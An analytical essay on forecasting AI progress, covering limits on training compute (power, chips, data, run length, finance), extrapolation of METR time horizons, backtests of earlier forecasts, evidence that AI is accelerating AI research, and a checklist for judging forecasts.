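Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to carry out. A developer spending under $1 billion waits about half a year for its chips, while a data centre costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years. So far, building times have been at the fast end of that range. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and takes 2.1 years to build.

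Gigawatt sites take two years to build, which also gives forecasters two years of warning. Any that will open before late 2028 should already be under construction. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That is about 2.2× a year, much slower than the 5× trend. Unless a larger site is being built that nobody outside has noticed, runs can keep to the trend only if they last longer, use more of each site or spread across several sites.

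### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reasoned that if one developer could get a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million by 2030. The total sold by the end of 2025 was 20 million. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, three years early.

The study was less accurate about the share of the supply that one run would get. It assumed that the leading company could devote 26% of the world's AI chips to a single run, but two years later OpenAI was using only 10–15% for all purposes. The world's supply has grown faster than the study required, but the largest known run uses a far smaller share of it than the study allowed.

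In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor beside it, and the packaging that joins the two. Memory is still a bottleneck. It made up 63% of AI chips' component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies supply most of it, according to a note by the investment bank Jefferies described in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

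The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says building a chip factory takes three to five years, so a plant begun now would start producing between late 2029 and 2031. Until then, extra supply has to come from plants already under way or from switching existing ones to AI products. Switching can be quick. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of Google's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026. But the 2024 study estimated that even if TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips from 2024, a single run could have used at most 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

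### Training data

The limit from data follows from the compute formula. If a developer trains on D tokens and uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and:

C = 6ND = 6D² / r

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Training a model on all of it once, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in August 2028. At 3× a year, it would do so in early 2030.

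The study's assumptions were too generous, partly because many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text supports only 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the faster trend would reach in August 2027.

The study was cautious in other ways. It excluded synthetic data, which developers now use heavily, and estimated that generating enough of it to train a larger model would roughly double the compute required. It counted images and video at about 22 tokens for each image or second of video, which adds some 400 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether training on more video improves a model's reasoning, which is partly why the range for data is the widest in the table.

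High-quality text may run out before text in general does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so that amount was evidently not a hard limit. But synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so text about other subjects may be harder to replace. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out at about the same time as compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029.

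### The length of a training run

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of training runs grows about 1.4× a year and would reach a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036.

Very long training runs are wasteful because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and its chips and methods stay as they were at the start. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of s years achieves effective compute proportional to s × e^(−gs), which is greatest when s = 1/g. If methods improve 3× a year, g is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and the best length is 11 months. If chip price-performance also improves 1.49× a year, the best length falls to 8 months. Developers can change some methods during a run, so the best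 length in practice is probably longer.

Once runs stop lengthening, growth of 5× a year falls to about 3.6× (5 / 1.4) unless developers add chips faster than before.

Communication delays set a more distant limit. Training processes text in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the network. Larger models need more layers and more batches, so beyond roughly 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP a run might not finish in time no matter how many chips it used.

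### Finance

A few companies own most AI chips, so their finances matter a great deal to projections of compute. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared these companies' capital expenditure (capex) with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Capex was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, the companies' combined capex would exceed their cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. As a group, they would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing capex at that rate. Oracle's capex had already passed its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. All five companies were still profitable, because they spread the cost of a data centre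 over its useful life in their accounts.

Hyperscalers have started raising outside money. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for new capacity and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion programme when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders then supplied nearly the whole amount:

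- About $34.5 billion pays for TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
- About $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google covering part of the risk.

The lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not.

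These two findings are compatible, because the first concerns what cloud companies can pay for out of their own cash and the second whether others will lend. But the case study is weaker evidence about the years ahead than about 2026. Larger companies guaranteed 91% of the debt, and one of the two guarantors, Google, belongs to a group that is itself running short of free cash. Lenders' confidence could also change much faster than a power grid or a chip factory, which makes the timing of this limit the hardest to predict. Unlike Epoch AI, The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck in the build-out.

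If the cost of the largest training run grew 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $260 billion in July 2030. If final runs still took 10–23% of research compute, the developer would spend $1.1–2.6 trillion on research compute that year.

Wall Street expects nothing like this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Suppose chip sales follow that spending, with price-performance improving 49% a year:

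| End of year | Installed capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 123 | 2.3× |
| 2028 | 237 | 1.9× |
| 2029 | 393 | 1.7× |
| 2030 | 646 | 1.6× |

Capacity keeps growing for years after spending levels off, but a training run growing 5× a year from Grok 4 would still reach 10% of a year's world compute at the start of 2030. Analysts have repeatedly forecast too little capex, so a forecast of flat spending may be too low. But once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, sustaining 4× growth means more than doubling capex every year, according to Epoch AI. At 2.7× a year (4 / 1.49), $1 trillion in 2027 becomes about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's world output.

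### How much growth is feasible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030. It adds that nobody knows whether investment will continue at the necessary level. The judgement is hard to turn into a number, because the document gives three different figures for growth in the largest runs:

| Growth by 2030 | Resulting run (FLOP) | Growth per year from Grok 4 |
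|---|---|---|
| 125× today's compute | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2.4× |
| 10,000× GPT-4's compute | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3.0× |
| 3,000× today's compute | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 4.3× |

In the last two columns, "today" means Grok 4 and 2030 means the end of the year. The first figure equals three years of growth at 5× a year and the third equals five, so the gap between them may come from different starting dates.

Growth of about 3× a year is a sensible central projection to 2030. It is consistent with the training run that the 2024 study found feasible, and the evidence on power and chips since then has been mostly favourable. Sustaining 5× a year to 2030 would require power, finance and run length all to turn out favourably. A loss of investor confidence could cut growth to 2× a year, and faster than any physical limit would.

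### Earlier predictions of a ceiling

People have predicted the end of this trend almost since OpenAI first measured it. *On AI and Compute* discusses two early responses, by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, which both argued that the pace of 2012–2018 was unsustainable. The most detailed prediction came from Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report with the same title as OpenAI's analysis. They extended the 3.4-month doubling time and priced the result at Google's cloud rates:

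- At the end of 2021, the largest run would cost about $450 million.
- By May 2023, it would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson, at $13 billion.
- By June 2026, it would cost more than the entire output of the US economy.

Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and had perhaps already broken, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date.

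They were right. If their trend had continued, the largest training run of June 2026 would have used about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as Grok 4. A run costing about $450 million did take place, but three and a half years later than projected.

Their advice has held up less well. They expected progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications, and recommended that governments focus on training researchers instead of simply buying more compute. Methods did become more important, but compute still grew about 5× a year, down from 11.5×. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the same Georgetown research centre, similarly interpreted slower growth at the start of the decade as a sign that demand for the largest models was weakening, but spending then rose enormously.

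Lohn and Musser's date was reliable because the trend was so steep. A tenfold error in a limit moves the date by ln 10 / ln g years, where g is the trend's annual growth factor divided by the limit's. When g is 11.5, that is 11 months. When they checked their estimate of chip supply, they similarly found that ten times as many chips would delay the ceiling by one year. A training run's share of world compute rises only 1.5× a year, so a tenfold error there moves the date by five and a half years. Today's ceilings are therefore much harder to date than the one Lohn and Musser found.

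### What slower compute growth would do to algorithmic progress

Slower growth in compute would also reduce measured gains in efficiency if some of those gains depend on scale, as the experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs suggest. In those experiments, the transformer's advantage grew in proportion to C^0.39. Suppose other improvements add a steady 1.6× a year, and compute growth slows from 5× to 2×:

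| Yearly growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 2× |
| Efficiency gains that depend on scale | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| Other efficiency gains | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Effective compute | 15× | 4.2× |

A forecaster who lowered compute growth but left efficiency growth at 3× a year would predict that effective compute grows 6× a year instead of 4.2×. After three years, the estimate would be about three times too high.

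The correction applies only to effective compute measured against the older design. On a transformer's own scaling curve, the 2× already includes everything the transformer loses from slower growth. It would leave out any future method that helps only at scales developers no longer reach.

Slower growth could also hold back research by limiting experiments, which use most of developers' research compute, though developers would still have plenty. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall if compute growth slows around 2029, because chips will keep improving and companies can keep training new models on existing capacity. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives a formula for the extreme case where the physical resources available each year stop growing. A developer that starts with one year's worth of compute would accumulate 6 times that amount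 after five years if efficiency stayed the same, and 14 times if efficiency doubled every two years. If the compute used in a single training run grew 5× a year, it would grow 3,125-fold over the same period.

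## Projecting abilities and judging the forecast

A forecaster can also skip the inputs and extend the trend in ability itself. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate:

horizon later = horizon now × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

### A backtest from March 2025

In March 2025 the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend 20 months, to November 2026, gives 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours. METR reported up to 27 hours that month, which the old trend would not have reached until December 2027.

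A forecaster who used more recent data would have done better. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. The table extends each rate to November 2026, starting from either March 2025 or GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

| Doubling time | From March 2025 | From August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 11 hours |
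| 185 days | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 135 days | 23 hours | 26 hours |

The 135-day rate already reflects models released between March and August, so only the August column tests it fairly. The projection in that column comes within an hour of METR's figure. Recent acceleration is not always a good guide, though. Greenblatt had earlier found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and by his account such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was far shorter.

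METR also changed its tasks twice during the period, so the backtest compares results from different sets of tasks. After the January 2026 change, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. In November it added much longer tasks.

Comparing headline figures across such a change is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and an increase to 27 hours in nine and a half months implies a doubling time of eight months, more than twice METR's 3.6 months. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and starting from that figure would give a doubling time of four months.

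*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares a new model with an earlier forecast by the same team, for tasks that a model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. Using data up to April 2026, the team had forecast that time horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released later in 2026, has a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, so even the lowest estimate is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

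The other forecast overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

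### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. The time until horizons reach that length is:

months = doubling time × log₂(167 / 27) = doubling time × 2.63

| Doubling time | A working month (167 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 135 days | 12 months (November 2027) | 28 months (March 2029) |
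| 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

The choice of trend moves the first date by nine months and the second by 21 months. The starting level matters less. If METR's human times are off by a factor of 2.3, the largest error considered earlier, the dates move by the time 1.2 doublings take, which is about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

The required reliability changes the forecast date by more than that. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as in the earlier example, reaching a month at 80% takes two more doublings, or another 7 to 14 months.

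### Whether the curve is flattening

An exponential curve and an S-curve look alike until growth slows, so a good fit to past data can't rule out a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and places the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025.

That midpoint implies a ceiling below roughly 5 hours. The curve they used reaches half its final height at the midpoint, so its ceiling must be less than twice its value at any later date. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve typically missed the measured horizons by only about 5 minutes.

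Opus 4.5, at 4.9 hours, had almost reached the simple S-curve's ceiling before the paper appeared in February 2026. The curve failed within months, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with even the lower bound of its interval, 5.3 hours, above the ceiling.

Its close fit had been weak evidence anyway, because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting two minutes for a one-minute horizon adds 1. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

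Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. The base-model curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this view, exponential growth continues only while developers keep finding new methods, which isn't guaranteed.

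The results so far also count against these dates. On an S-curve, percentage growth is already falling by the midpoint, but METR's doubling time shortened from 135 days (about 4.4 months) in 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. The general argument could still be right, since a plateau could come later. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they meant to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Limits on compute and money could also slow progress, whatever the shape of the past data.

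### When the tests wear out

A projection is hard to check without tasks long enough to test it. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 100 months of skilled work, or more than eight working years. Developers could release several generations of models before testers finished collecting the human times.

Estimated times are cheaper, but the forecast then depends on someone's guess about how long the work would take. It also depends on whether people's failed attempts are counted. METR's averages leave them out, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28–47%. That is about half a doubling, so it moves the projected dates by only two to four months. The effect could be larger on longer tasks if more people give up.

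A test that has become too easy can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in the no-written-steps test, so the high end of its estimated horizon is more than seven times the low end. If METR's new tasks also become too easy, a flat trend in 2027 could reflect that rather than a stall in AI progress.

### From checkable tasks to judgement

METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America, such training is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November results fit that account. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

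Data from inside OpenAI show a gap even on shorter tasks. With a 27-hour horizon, METR's formula would give a 90% chance of success on a three-hour task if the curve has the slope used in the earlier example (27 / (27 + 3) = 0.9). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

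A success rate of 46% suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on this work. Reaching a horizon of one working month from there takes 5.8 doublings, which would last until August 2028 at the fast rate and April 2030 at the slow one. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

Naam finds a much larger gap, but part of it comes from the figure he uses for comparison. He infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. His 26.7 hours looks too high, because METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success. A quarter of METR's figure would put the 80% horizon at about 7 hours, still more than 30 times OpenAI's internal figure.

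Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, although from a lower level, which is evidence that progress carries over. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to get better at judgement, but has no good basis for assuming it will improve at the rate measured on coding.

### AI that speeds up its own development

All these projections assume a fixed doubling time, which would shorten if AI sped up AI research. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took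 no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. The public part of the evidence is mostly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
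|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions make this estimate the hardest part for outsiders to check, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that anyone looking only at released models could see a single jump with no lasting change in pace, and that the acceleration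 becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

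Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps, and the figures in the first are an illustration using growth rates from earlier sections:

1. Suppose compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and efficiency adds 1.0, for a total of 1.7. Doubling the total to 3.4 without faster growth in compute means efficiency must add 2.7, so it has to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
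2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×, which is consistent with a tenfold speed-up, but the amount of code they produce suggests a smaller one. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding made up half of a researcher's work and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8×. AI does help with other work, and it has improved since then, so the true figure could be much higher, but the public data don't establish that it is tenfold.

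The clearest bottlenecks to faster AI progress are compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On Mowshowitz's reading, METR has not yet found anything that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted that analysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that overall progress will lag behind measures such as code written and experiments run. In September, people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

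Even a small compounding speed-up matters for a projection. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month in 8.7 months, barely sooner than the 9.5 months it would take at a constant doubling time. But it reaches a working year in 17 months instead of 22. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into 36 months (3.6 / 0.1), after which it gives an infinite horizon. No real process could follow it that far, so a forecaster who assumes a shrinking doubling time should also say when it stops shrinking.

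The opposite mistake is to count the speed-up twice. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from 2026 models, so it may already reflect AI's help with research. Halving it because research now goes twice as fast would then count that help again.

### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on trends of this kind, and its forecast dates have moved with them. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

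By August, the group had come to doubt its reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the excess over 1× doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers 1.5× as fast and the excess doubles every six months, they will be 2× as fast after six months and 3× after a year.

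Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that if METR is right, AI is making progress 1.7× as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless developers deliberately slow down considerably, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

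That is a large revision to base on one assessment of one company. If the true acceleration were 1.3×, which is within the range METR considers unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2× (1.3^0.8). Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that they may have made modelling errors, but they doubt these would overturn their main conclusions.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters about a different event in April and May 2026. Its June results were very different, with the median expert giving 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

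| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 167-hour horizon on checkable tasks | September 2027 to June 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

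The panel's event is much harder to reach because it covers every occupation, and a single one that is hard to automate would delay it. The panel's dates also assume that the event happens this century, and its members answered before the METR assessment and most of the year's results in mathematics.

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

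The forecasts are about different events, but that explains only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's forecast for "virtually all tasks" is close in scope to the panel's, and the dates are still about two decades apart. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement, mostly about whether fast progress in coding and AI research will soon spread to other work. The trend-based forecasters put great weight on AI speeding up research, a process with little history. The panel relies on judgement, and superforecasters' judgement was too cautious about AI in 2022. Neither side has a good enough record to dismiss the other.

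### A checklist for judging a forecast

These questions apply to any forecast of AI ability. The working-month projection serves as the example.

1. What exactly does it predict, and who will decide? "AI will do a month's work" leaves too much open. "By the end of 2027, METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for a public model" can be scored.
2. How far does it go beyond the data? The longest reported horizon is 27 hours, so the forecast extends the record about sixfold, into a range where few human times exist.
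3. What is the reference class, the set of past cases that resemble this one? One-year forecasts of benchmark scores did well in 2025. Longer extensions of steep trends have a worse record, as the compute trend of 2012–2018 shows. A forecast for the end of 2027 is closer to the first group.
4. Which other curves fit? A seven-month doubling gives June 2028, an S-curve could mean never, and a shrinking doubling time brings the date forward only slightly.
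5. How would the method have done in the past? The seven-month rate was too slow by a factor of nearly four over 20 months. The 135-day rate worked well from August 2025, but across a change of tasks.
6. How probable is it? "Likely" can't be scored. The two faster trends reach 167 hours before the end of 2027 and the slowest does not. After allowing for the chance that METR has no suitable tasks by then, about 55% seems reasonable.
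7. What would change it? By late May 2027, the fast trend gives 86 hours and the slow one 49. A well-measured horizon under 49 hours should lower the probability substantially, and one above 86 should raise it. For forecasts that place human-level AI decades away, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two triggers for a rethink: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.
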